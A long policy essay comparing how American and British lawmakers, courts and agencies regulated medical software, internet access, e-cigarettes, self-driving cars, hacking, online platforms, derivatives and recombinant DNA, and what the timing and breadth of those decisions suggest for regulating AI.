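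### A wide ruling on the early internet

In Reno v. ACLU (1997) the Court did not wait. Congress had made it a crime to put "indecent" or "patently offensive" material online where children could see it. The Court could have struck down those provisions and left open how far the First Amendment protected the internet in general. It held instead that online speech deserved full protection, unlike speech on radio and television, which the government could regulate more heavily. At the time, about 40 million people used the internet. (Another part of the same statute, Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, survived.)

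Website owners learned early which rules applied to them, and lower courts did not have to decide the level of protection again for each new kind of site. The ruling also made later regulation harder. Congress passed a narrower law aimed at commercial websites in 1998, but courts blocked it and it never took effect.

Reno depended partly on facts that later changed. The Court accepted a finding that internet users seldom come across content by accident, which was reasonable when people had to type an address or follow a link. TikTok's main feed now chooses videos for its users. In 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. It distinguished Reno as a case about a ban on speech between adults, and noted how much the internet had changed since the 1990s. Reno had by then given publishers a clear rule for 28 years, during which children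 could easily access pornography.

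## Technologies that regulators approached slowly or informally

An agency doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit to return to a question it left open. American agencies were free to do this with medical software, internet access, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars, and in each case they either moved slowly or began with nonbinding statements. Cortez and Wansley drew on these four technologies to argue that regulators hesitate too much, so the sample probably makes hesitation look worse than it is.

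### Medical software

Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, partly because of faults in its software, and at least three of them died. The FDA already had power over medical devices, and in 1987 it published a draft policy on when it would treat software as a device. It proposed not to regulate most programs if a competent person would check their output before it affected a patient. The agency revised the draft in 1989, never made it final and eventually withdrew it. It did not issue final guidance on medical apps until 2013.

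The exemption made sense for a program that added up a drug dose, since a nurse could redo the sum, but it makes less sense for one that has learned from a million scans, because a doctor may have no way to check its answer. Cortez argues that the policy had become counterproductive as computers changed, but the harm is hard to measure. In 2010 an FDA official said that in two years the agency had received 260 reports of faults in health information systems that could have hurt patients, including 44 injuries and six deaths. Most reports were voluntary, so the true numbers may be much higher, and nobody knows how many of these injuries a binding rule would have prevented.

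The FDA was also slow to replace its old policy. According to MobiHealthNews' *FDA reneged on its promise to take a risk-based approach*, it began drafting guidance before 2012 on decision-support software, which helps doctors choose a diagnosis or treatment. Congress acted first with the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed several kinds of software from the FDA's control, including some decision-support tools whose reasoning a doctor can review. McCarty (2022), in *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*, reported that the FDA then took six years and two drafts to explain how it interpreted that exemption. The agency's advice on what software makers should submit dated from 2005, and McCarty (2021), in *New FDA draft guidance seen as vital for digital companies*, described a proposed replacement in November 2021.

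The 2022 guidance pleased few of the people who had waited for it. Brad Thompson, a regulatory lawyer, criticized the FDA for extending its control to software that doctors use for urgent decisions. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, argued that the guidance had added uncertainty for AI tools built into medical records and might keep them out of those records altogether, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed the guidance for some tools that give a doctor a single recommendation.

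Meanwhile the FDA dealt with AI one product at a time. Most makers ask it to clear a device as substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which is a very narrow form of approval. By January 2023 the agency had cleared or approved more than 500 devices that used AI, and the law firm Cooley (2023) thought this experience had taught it where its rules caused difficulty. This is the best evidence for narrow decisions in the history of medical software, because the FDA saw hundreds of real products before it revised its general guidance. It saw them because firms needed its permission to sell. A regulator that only penalised AI developers after accidents would learn much less from the same number of decisions.

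Reviewing each product individually works poorly for software that its maker wants to change every few weeks. In 2017 the FDA began a pilot with nine software makers to test whether it could vet firms as well as products. The agency concluded that its existing procedures could not keep up, as Medtech Insight's *Regulating Software As A Medical Device Will Take Paradigm Shift* reported. In *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA*, Cortez described a wider set of experiments that moved scrutiny from before sale to after it and handed some reviews to bodies outside government, and he warned that the experiments themselves needed evaluation. Congress later adopted a more modest remedy, which since the end of 2022 has let a maker get a plan for future changes approved along with the device.

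The narrow part of the FDA's approach worked tolerably well, but its general policy was broad, informal and badly out of date. The agency delayed even though it had the authority to act at any time before 2016. By the time it was ready to say which decision-support software it would regulate, Congress had decided part of the question in the industry's favour. That decision may have been right for low-risk tools, but the FDA could no longer make a different one.

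### Internet access

Cortez published his praise of the FCC's binding internet rules in 2014. A federal appeals court struck down most of them that January.

The dispute was about whether internet providers are common carriers, which must serve everyone on fair terms. American law treats telephone companies this way but regulates "information services" much more lightly. In 2002 the FCC had classified cable internet as an information service. The court held that the agency therefore could not forbid providers to block or discriminate against websites, because that amounted to treating the providers as common carriers. In 2015 the FCC reclassified providers as common carriers and wrote stricter rules, which a court upheld the next year.

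After a change of president, the FCC proposed to undo all this. Boliek, Brennan and colleagues (2017) commented on the draft order on 4 December 2017, in *Dr. Prieger on FCC's Restoring Internet Freedom Draft Order*, and the agency adopted the repeal ten days later. A court upheld most of the repeal in 2019. In *Pragmatic, Progressive* (2020), the Consumer Federation of America complained of the "extreme deference" given to the agency and predicted that somebody would certainly reverse the agency's decision.

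The FCC reversed the repeal in 2024. But that year the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. In January 2025 an appeals court interpreted the statute itself and held that internet providers offer an information service, so the FCC could not treat them as common carriers. The end of judicial deference, which the Federation had objected to when it protected the repeal, helped defeat the rules the Federation wanted.

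| Period | Federal rules against blocking or slowing websites |
|---|---|
| 2004–2011 | Principles the FCC could not enforce |
| 2011–2014 | Binding rules, until a court struck down most of them |
| 2014–2015 | None |
| 2015–2018 | Stricter binding rules |
| Since 2018 | None, because courts blocked the 2024 rules before they took effect |

Binding rules were therefore in force for little more than five of the 22 years after Powell's speech. Cortez was right that the FCC should not have relied on principles for long, but he overestimated binding rules, because each new FCC majority could change them and each court could reinterpret the statute. Only Congress could have settled the matter, but it never passed a law to do so.

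These reversals did less visible damage than either side had predicted. Providers did not start blocking websites on a large scale after 2018. This is weak evidence that the FCC could have waited for serious abuses before acting, because providers still had reasons to hold back. They knew that the rules might return, and California had passed its own law in 2018, which a federal appeals court refused to block. Providers were not entirely neutral either. Researchers at Northeastern University found that American mobile carriers slowed video services even when their networks were not busy.

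The FCC's main weakness was its reliance on an old statute that Congress had not written with broadband in mind. Narrowness had little to do with the outcome, because the principles and the later rules applied to the whole industry. The FCC also announced the principles fairly early. An AI regulator that relies on a general consumer-protection law could have the same problem even if it acts quickly.

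### E-cigarettes

The FDA's first decision on e-cigarettes was early, narrow and binding, and the agency lost in court. In 2009 it refused entry to a shipment from a company called Sottera, arguing that e-cigarettes were unapproved drug-delivery devices. Wansley recounts that an appeals court rejected this argument because Sottera had not advertised its products as a treatment. The FDA then chose to regulate e-cigarettes as tobacco.

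The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 forbids firms to sell a tobacco product introduced after February 2007 until the FDA has found it "appropriate for the protection of the public health". At first the act covered only cigarettes and a few similar products, so the FDA had to make a rule to extend it to e-cigarettes. The agency announced that plan in 2011, proposed the rule in April 2014 and finished it in May 2016. In the proposal, it admitted that it did not have enough data to know how e-cigarettes affected public health.

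| Year | High school students who vaped in the past month | What the FDA had done |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | Announced that it would regulate e-cigarettes as tobacco |
| 2014 | 13.4% | Proposed a rule |
| 2016 | 11.3% | Put the rule into effect, with grace periods |
| 2019 | 27.5% | Extended the grace periods, until a court stopped it |
| 2023 | 10.0% | Refused most flavoured products |
| 2025 | 7.1% | Authorised about three dozen products, mostly tobacco-flavoured |

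These figures come from the National Youth Tobacco Survey. Wansley cites the first two. The 2023 figure is from *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students* (Jamal, Park-Lee and colleagues, 2024), and the last is from FDA's *Results from the Annual National Youth Tobacco Survey (NYTS)* (2026).

The worst rise in youth vaping came after the rule took effect, so people often blame the grace periods. Products already on sale in August 2016 could stay on the market while their makers prepared applications. In 2017 the FDA issued guidance, without public comment, that postponed the deadline for e-cigarette applications to 2022 and let products stay on sale until it had ruled on their applications. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from a lawsuit by several health groups against the FDA, says this guidance contributed to an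 epidemic of youth vaping. A federal court struck down the guidance in 2019, and the final deadline became September 2020.

The guidance was unlawful, but it probably explains less of the rise than the complaint implies. Under the original timetable, a firm that applied by November 2018 could have kept selling for another year, until after the 2019 survey. Juul, the brand most closely associated with the rise, went on sale in June 2015, so it qualified for the grace period. If the rule had taken effect 15 months sooner, Juul would have needed approval before going on sale. The five years the FDA spent on the rule and its generous terms for existing products probably mattered more than the informal extension in 2017.

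In January 2020 the FDA made a narrow decision that turned out badly. It announced that it would act first against cartridges in flavours other than tobacco and menthol, because teenagers preferred cartridges to other types of vape, as the Fifth Circuit (2026) recounts in VDX Distro v. FDA. Many teenagers switched to disposable vapes in the same sweet flavours. By 2025, two thirds of young vapers mostly used disposables, and 64 percent reported using a single brand, Geek Bar, which the FDA had not authorised. When a regulator acts against only one product, customers may move to a close substitute.

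The FDA then refused applications for millions of flavoured products. It had declined to set fixed criteria and promised to assess each application individually, but it generally required evidence that a flavoured vape helped adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured one. Companies complained that the agency had earlier told them they would probably not need long-term studies. In FDA v. Wages and White Lion (2025), the Supreme Court held that the FDA had not unlawfully changed its position on what applicants must show. The Court did not decide whether the agency should have set its standard by issuing a rule.

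In *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), three Fifth Circuit judges ruled against the agency on that question. They held that the FDA should have invited public comment before adopting the standard, because it bound an open-ended class of companies. Chenery II lets agencies set policy case by case, but an agency that applies one unwritten test to thousands of firms may lose that protection. Nearly six years after the application deadline, the FDA was again unsure what it could require of a company selling flavored vapes.

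Youth vaping nevertheless fell sharply, from about 20 percent of middle and high school students in 2019 to 6 percent in 2024, according to Science News' *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth*. The FDA's refusals probably helped, but other events may have too. Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019, an outbreak of lung injuries frightened the public that year, and the pandemic kept teenagers out of school, where many got their vapes.

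The best argument for having let the e-cigarette market grow is the benefit to smokers. Wansley could cite only one large randomised trial, from New Zealand, in which 7.3 percent of smokers given e-cigarettes had quit after six months, against 5.8 percent given patches. The difference was too small to be conclusive. A Cochrane review of later trials found with high certainty that nicotine e-cigarettes help more people quit than patches or gum do, perhaps three or four more in every hundred who try. Smoking kills more than 480,000 Americans a year, so an early ban could have led to many deaths. The fear that vaping would lead a generation to cigarettes also looks less justified than it did. Richardson (2026), the head of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, reports that only 1.8 percent of high school students smoked in 2025.

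But smokers could also have had e-cigarettes under an early general rule. From 2016 Britain limited the nicotine in vaping liquid to about a third of the strength of Juul's American cartridges, while its health authorities encouraged smokers to switch to vaping. Despite the limit, British teenagers later took up disposable e-cigarettes too, but the British case shows that a regulator can keep a product available to adults without leaving its design to the makers.

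The benefit of sweet flavours is less clear. In May the FDA (2026) authorised four vaping products from Glas, including the first fruit flavours. Perrone (2026), in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization*, reported that smokers who tried Glas vapes were much more likely to switch completely from cigarettes, but that the mango and blueberry flavours did no better than a tobacco-flavoured vape. The FDA accepted them anyway because users have to unlock the device, which it expected to keep teenagers away. In August it let Juul sell a new model with an age check, according to CBS News' *Juul can sell updated e-cigarette with age-verification system, FDA says* (2026). If such locks work, the FDA gained something by waiting, because it could hardly have asked for them in 2009.

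### Self-driving cars

The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had clear power over self-driving cars, because a 1966 statute lets it set safety standards for any motor vehicle. In 2013 it said that premature regulation might slow the development of safer cars, and it left licensing to the states. It advised them to allow self-driving cars on public roads only for testing, with a licensed driver ready to take over.

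The agency published fuller guidance in September 2016. It asked makers to assess their cars against 15 points, such as how the software would handle a failure, but no law obliged them to answer. In 2017 the agency cut the list to 12 points and stressed that the guidance was voluntary. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal standards did not cover how well software drives. A firm could therefore put its software on the road in an otherwise ordinary car unless a state objected.

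In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee assigned to watch the road had been streaming a television programme. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety practices and Arizona's weak oversight. They recommended that NHTSA require firms to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, but the agency kept the assessments voluntary.

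In June 2021 NHTSA changed its approach to collecting information by ordering makers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or the more common driver-assistance systems. The order was broad and binding, but it did not set requirements for how cars were built. NHTSA issued it under its power to investigate defects, so the agency did not need to write a safety standard first.

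The reports made narrow enforcement more useful, because one regulator's order for crash reports could support separate decisions about very different products. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its first reports. In December 2023, following a federal investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add safeguards to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The investigation found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system.

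Safety data from Waymo are the best evidence that waiting helped. In 2025, Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. The company chose where its cars drove, so the result may not apply to snowy rural roads. But the gap is large, and anyone can check part of the comparison against the crashes Waymo had to report to the government.

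If NHTSA had turned its 2013 advice into a binding national rule, Waymo could not have offered rides in cars with an empty driver's seat until somebody changed the rule. This is a good reason not to write a detailed design rule too soon. There was also a good reason to require crash reports earlier, because a reporting requirement in 2016 would have blocked no design and would have given the agency five more years of data.

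In 2025 the federal government kept mandatory crash reporting but reduced some of its requirements, and it made exemptions from old standards easier to obtain. It also planned to propose rules in 2026 to adapt equipment standards, such as those for windscreen wipers, to cars without human controls. These plans would remove obstacles to driverless cars but would not set a minimum level of skill for the software. At the start of 2026, NHTSA was still judging that skill after cars were on the road, through investigations and recalls.

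### Wansley's predictions after ten years

Wansley wrote in 2016, when the largest tobacco companies were buying vape makers. Lorillard had paid $135 million for the brand blu, and Altria, Reynolds and Japan Tobacco had entered the market after it. He doubted that rules stricter than the FDA's proposal were still politically possible, because "one of the most powerful industries in Washington" could now oppose them. He also thought voters might lose interest in restrictions as vaping became respectable.

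Through 2025, the habits he had worried about mostly proved weaker than public alarm about teenagers. Altria paid $12.8 billion for a third of Juul in 2018, but the FDA still refused nearly every sweet flavour. Congress raised the age limit, and in 2022 it gave the agency power over synthetic nicotine, which some firms had adopted to escape the rules.

His prediction looks better in 2026. On 8 May the FDA issued guidance that lets unauthorised e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches stay on sale if their applications have passed an initial check that involves no scientific review. Senior officials in its tobacco centre had not known this was coming, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Industry influence is an obvious possible explanation, though the staff's ignorance does not prove it. The FDA also had a practical reason to change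 something. Altria (2026), which has sued over the application rule, says that the agency faces a backlog of millions of applications and has issued even its recent approvals long after the 180-day legal deadline.

The industry is also less united than Wansley expected. Subsidiaries of Altria and Reynolds complain that slow reviews hold back their products while illegal Chinese ones flood the market, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. Wansley had thought that big tobacco firms and health campaigners might briefly share an interest in restricting vapes, and that the chance had passed. But health groups also want the illegal products gone, so both sides now have an interest in enforcement against importers. The FDA's greatest difficulty with disposables has been getting them off the shelves, because many small sellers and settled demand can frustrate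 a rule even when lobbyists fail to block it.

Two crashes might have set off the backlash against self-driving cars that Wansley feared, but both hurt the firms involved far more than the industry. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, while Waymo expanded to more cities. State regulators may deserve some credit, since California could suspend one company's permit without stopping the others. That narrow decision worked because the state already had a general permit system.

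He was more accurate about inattentive drivers. He wanted to ban road tests of cars that drive themselves but expect a human to take over in an emergency, because people stop paying attention. Herzberg's death and the Autopilot crashes fit that concern. But his ban would not have covered Autopilot, which operates in ordinary cars and officially requires the driver to supervise it at all times. He also noted that Google, after seeing its own test passengers, had given up on cars that hand control back to a human. Waymo's later record suggests that this was a good decision.

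### What the four cases can support

The four regulators differed in more than how widely they decided.

| Technology | Scope | Timing | Binding force | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software | Narrow reviews under a wide general policy | Policy decades out of date | Reviews binding, policy not | Clear until Congress reduced it in 2016 |
| Internet access | Wide | Fairly early | Informal, then binding on and off | Disputed throughout |
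| E-cigarettes | Narrow at first, then wide in effect | Late | Binding rule, weakened by guidance | Incomplete until 2016 |
| Self-driving cars | Narrow recalls, wide reporting duty | Reporting five years after first full guidance | Voluntary until 2021, then partly binding | Clear |

Narrowness is not the main cause of failure in any row. Deciding narrowly was most harmful when the FDA singled out vape cartridges and most helpful when California suspended only Cruise. The main problem seems to have been lateness for e-cigarettes and doubtful authority for internet access. For medical software, lateness and informality are hard to separate, because an agency that never finalizes a draft is regulating both late and informally.

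These four cases cannot show how often any of these approaches succeeds. There is no comparison group of technologies that the same agencies regulated early and broadly, and too many things changed at once to separate their effects. All four cases are American, and none posed a risk of the kind of sudden catastrophe people fear from advanced AI. A regulator could reverse a mistake about strawberry-flavored vapes or windscreen wipers, though only after some harm to health or loss of money.

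The history of e-cigarettes shows that an agency can restrict an industry even after waiting for it to grow, and medical software shows that an agency can wait for decades without producing a better policy. The agencies learned most where the law required firms to give them information. Device makers had to describe their products to the FDA before selling them, vape makers eventually had to do the same, and car companies had to report crashes. In its 2016 guidance, NHTSA also asked for information, but answering was voluntary, so firms could choose what to disclose.

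## Technologies that met broad decisions early

American regulators took years to make binding rules for e-cigarettes and self-driving cars. In other cases, lawmakers have quickly settled a broad question about a young technology, either by restricting it or by promising to leave it alone. The table lists five such decisions and how long each lasted before lawmakers made a major retreat from it. These decisions are remembered partly because they caused trouble or long arguments, so they are not a fair sample of early rules.

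| Decision | Type | First major retreat | Years | Who retreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British limits on road locomotives, 1865 | Restriction | 1896 | 31 | Parliament |
| US law against computer hacking, 1986 | Restriction | 2021 | 35 | Supreme Court |
| US legal shield for websites, 1996 | Permission | 2018, for sex trafficking only | 22 | Congress |
| US exemption of most swaps, 2000 | Permission | 2010 | 10 | Congress, after a financial crisis |
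| US guidelines on recombinant DNA, 1976 | Restriction | 1979 | 2.5 | The agency that wrote them |

Swaps are private contracts to exchange payments that depend on something else, such as an interest rate. Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms.

### Britain's walking flagman

The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam engines on British roads to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. Someone also had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and help them with their horses. Horses bolting at the sight of an engine were a real danger, but the act also suited established businesses. According to The Independent, it followed intense lobbying by carriage operators and railways.

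In 1878 Parliament cut the distance in England to 20 yards and dropped the flag from the wording, but kept the walker. Lawmakers had been thinking of heavy traction engines, but the rules also applied to petrol cars when those appeared. In 1896, after motorists campaigned for a change, Parliament exempted light vehicles and raised their speed limit to 14 miles per hour. The exemption was fairly easy to pass because heavy engines stayed under the old acts, so nobody had to reopen the question of how to regulate them. In 1916 a barrister writing in Commercial Motor complained that each act had repealed or altered parts of earlier ones, so readers constantly had to check which sections were still in force.

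AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), an essay from a free-market think tank, treats the 1865 act as a warning about AI. It argues that the act denied people faster travel and kept them from learning how to behave around fast vehicles, so more of them were hurt once the limits ended. The essay gives no accident figures to support this.

Historians disagree about how much the acts held back British motoring. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in 1886, so for most of those 31 years there were no petrol cars to restrict. American carmakers, who faced no such national law, also started later than the Germans and the French. The acts may have done more harm to steam carriages, which British engineers had been building since the 1820s and might have improved if the law had allowed the carriages to go faster than walking pace. Parliament relaxed the restrictions within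 about ten years of Benz's patent, which is slow by the standards of AI but quicker than the acts' reputation suggests.

### A hacking law with a vague centre

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to "exceed authorized access" to a computer. Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* explains that the act defines this as using permitted access to obtain information the person is "not entitled" to obtain. Congress did not say who decides what a person is entitled to obtain. The Justice Department came to argue that people broke the law if they used a computer for a purpose its owner had forbidden. On that reading, an employee who checked football scores at work could be committing a crime.

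Congress amended the act several times, but mostly to extend it. Appeals courts disagreed about the government's reading, so the same conduct could be a federal crime in one part of the country and not in another. The Supreme Court first interpreted the act in 2021, in Van Buren v. United States, according to Cooley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not violated the act, because it covers only people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA "Exceeds Authorized Access" Issue* (2021) calls this a "gates-up-or-down" approach.

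Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* reports that the Court was not persuaded by the government's assurance that its own charging policy would keep prosecutors away from trivial cases. Dickinson argues more generally that nobody can prosecute every violation of a broad law, so officials have to choose, and they may pick a person first and look for an offence afterwards.

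The act's breadth also helped prosecutors, who could use it against kinds of attack that hardly anyone had imagined in 1986, without waiting for Congress to describe each one. A narrow statute about the hacking methods of the time would have needed constant amendment. The trouble came from one undefined phrase, which Congress could have clarified in a sentence at any time in those 35 years.

The phrase is still only partly clear. Akin Gump notes that the Court did not say how someone has to get past a closed gate. If a website's terms of use forbid AI agents but nothing stops an agent from opening the page, lawyers can still argue about whether the gate is up or down. An agent that breaks through a password has plainly met a closed gate, but the act punishes intentional access, and the developer may not have intended the agent to do that.

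### The shield for websites

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable as the publisher of a user's post, partly because it removed some offensive messages, so a service that removed nothing would have been safer from liability. Less than a year later, Congress responded with Section 230, which bars treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts.

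Congress left unclear whether Section 230 protected a website that knew a post was libellous. In libel law a newspaper is responsible for what it prints, while a bookseller is usually responsible only after learning that a book is libellous. Section 230 plainly kept websites from being treated like newspapers, but it did not mention booksellers. A federal appeals court took up the question in Zeran v. America Online (1997). Someone had posted fake advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and had listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared. The court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the posts. The judges feared that services would otherwise delete anything that anyone complained about.

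The court could have decided only whether AOL had reacted fast enough. It chose the broad reading instead, and other appeals courts followed it, so a 1990s decision about one bulletin board became the rule for social networks with billions of users.

Twenty-six years later, the Supreme Court had a chance to reconsider that reading. Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, was killed in the 2015 Paris attacks. Her family sued Google, arguing that it had helped the terrorist group ISIS by letting it use YouTube. A lower court held that Section 230 blocked most of the claims, and the Supreme Court agreed to review that holding. In *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), a short unsigned opinion, the Justices declined to interpret Section 230. They had just rejected a nearly identical claim against Twitter on other grounds, so the family seemed to have little or no case whatever the section meant.

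This was a textbook narrow decision, and it was probably right for that lawsuit. But when a court leaves a question open, the previous answer stays in force, and here that answer was very broad. A regulator that declines to decide about AI may likewise be confirming a broad decision that someone else made earlier.

By then, much of the internet had developed under Zeran. Meta, Microsoft, Reddit, Yelp, Craigslist and the foundation behind Wikipedia all filed briefs supporting Google. This resembles the entrenchment Wansley described, but civil liberties groups also supported Google, and a small forum may need the protection more than Meta does.

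Lawyers and judges still dispute whether Zeran gave Congress what it wanted. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that courts had read far too much into Section 230. Senator Ron Wyden, who helped write it, urged the Court to uphold the ruling for Google in Gonzalez. His view about 25 years later is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1996, but it does count against the idea that the courts overrode Congress's intent.

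Congress added an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking in 2018. Courthouse News reported that at the time of the Gonzalez ruling, both parties disliked Section 230 but had not agreed on how to reform it. In 2024 an appeals court let a mother sue TikTok over a dangerous video it had recommended to her daughter. The court relied partly on the Supreme Court's remarks in Moody that a platform's selection of posts is its own speech. Courts rather than Congress may therefore revise Section 230, and Moody, a free speech case, may matter more to that revision than Gonzalez did.

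### The swaps exemption

The swaps exemption began as an attempt to stop a regulator from asking questions about derivatives, which are contracts, including swaps, whose value depends on something else. In April 1998 Brooksley Born, head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), asked other financial officials whether the government was watching private derivatives closely enough. Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin replied that the financial industry was "petrified", according to notes described in the Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*.

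Born went ahead in May with a "concept release", which asked for public comment on broad questions and imposed no rules. On the same day Rubin, the Federal Reserve's chairman Alan Greenspan and the SEC's chairman Arthur Levitt announced their "grave concerns" about it, saying it might cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts. That fear had some basis, because the law on swaps was unclear, and the industry wanted a guarantee, as Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* recounts. But a White House adviser, Sarah Rosen, pointed out in an email that, by the Treasury's argument, officials could never discuss regulating any market because the discussion might unsettle it.

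In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had made huge bets with derivatives, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve arranged a $3.6 billion private rescue. A month later Congress barred the CFTC from acting on derivatives for six months so that a group of senior officials could study them. The group included Greenspan, Levitt and Lawrence Summers, who had also opposed Born's inquiry and had since succeeded Rubin at the Treasury. In 1999 it recommended excluding many private derivatives from the CFTC's control, partly because financial contracts are harder to manipulate than physical commodities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. Congress broadly followed this advice in that act.

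The pause therefore led to a permanent exemption. Before 2000 the CFTC had exempted many swaps by its own rules, which it could in principle reconsider, but only Congress could undo the statute. The statute also barred the states, which regulate insurance, from regulating the credit default swaps sold by the insurer American International Group (AIG), as Insurance Journal (2011) reported. These swaps work much like insurance, since the seller pays if a borrower defaults. Greenspan had warned in the April meeting that once officials began changing the rules they could not put the cork back in the bottle, but he seems to have worried much less about whether they could reverse an exemption.

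By June 2008 the face value of private derivatives worldwide had grown from $95 trillion to $673 trillion. Face value is the amount used to calculate payments, and far exceeds what the parties can lose. AIG had sold protection on $79 billion of mortgage-related investments and could not pay when those investments fell in value, so the government rescued it.

In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, whose members included Born, concluded that the 2000 act was "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". The Commission also found that regulators had ample power in many other areas and had chosen not to use it, so the exemption was only part of a wider failure to act. The Federal Reserve, for example, could have set stricter standards for mortgages.

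Three dissenting members, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, argued in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* that "too little regulation" was too simple an explanation, because house prices also soared and banks also failed in European countries with stricter rules. They thought derivatives unrelated to credit had played no meaningful part in the crisis. The Cato Institute, which favours free markets, treats AIG as the only significant case in which derivatives caused major losses, and says that ordinary mortgage investments cost AIG about as much.

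Legal scholars also dispute what the act changed. Stout (2011), in *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis*, called it the main cause of the crisis. She argued that courts had for centuries refused to enforce purely speculative contracts made outside an exchange, and that Congress suddenly removed that restraint. Mahoney (2018), in *Deregulation and the Subprime Crisis*, replied that firms had traded such derivatives lawfully for decades, so the act only confirmed existing practice. He added that even a ban would probably not have prevented the crisis. The evidence from Europe makes Stout's strongest claim hard to accept. But Mahoney agrees that the act stopped regulators from curbing the market, and this restriction made the act as broad a decision as a ban would have been.

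Congress required much more swaps trading to go through exchanges and clearing houses in 2010, ten years after the exemption. The near-collapse in 1998 had not changed its mind. Rubin later said the industry's opposition had been insurmountable in the 1990s. *From bombs to boons* instead emphasises changing ideas about risk, which made a lightly supervised market seem acceptable. The two explanations are compatible, and Born suspected that some officials disliked regulation on principle while others wanted to keep the banks happy. In either case, Congress reopened the question only after a disaster. A promise to leave AI developers alone could last just as long, especially if it also bound the states.

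### Guidelines that their authors could change

In 1973 biologists at a conference worried that joining genes from different organisms might turn a harmless bacterium into a dangerous one. The following year a panel of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and recommended precautions to match the suspected risk of each experiment (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, banning the experiments that seemed most dangerous. For the rest, the guidelines set four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory care to sealed, ultra-secure buildings, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

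The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research were an early, broad and strict decision about a danger that might not exist, since nobody had yet fallen ill. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, who directed the NIH, explained that it did not wait because the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were losing their influence over scientists and towns were threatening to ban the research. A full study of the environmental effects could have taken years, so he issued the guidelines first and finished the study afterwards.

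Fredrickson wrote that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision. They had been written with advice from too few experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria, E. coli K-12, could cause an epidemic. But the guidelines included no procedure for changing them. Opponents of the research focused on how the NIH was making its changes, and government lawyers wanted further hearings. One lawsuit sought to stop all the research, and another sought to block an experiment designed to measure the risk. The guidelines stayed "practically frozen" for 30 months before the NIH released a new version.

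The revised guidelines, which took effect in January 1979, included a procedure for making further changes. The NIH had to publish any proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee met. The committee then discussed the proposal in public, and the director decided. The first revision had taken two and a half years, but the NIH made four more in just over three years. In January 1980 it relaxed the rules for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. But when two scientists proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code, the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH money.

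The NIH could move this fast because it needed nobody else's permission and could withhold grants from anyone who disobeyed. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research, some with heavy penalties, but scientists lobbied against them and neither house voted on any of them. Fredrickson thought that the more formal the guidelines became, the harder it would be to keep up with new information. If Congress had written the containment levels into a statute, laboratories might have waited as long as British motorists did for the rules to be relaxed.

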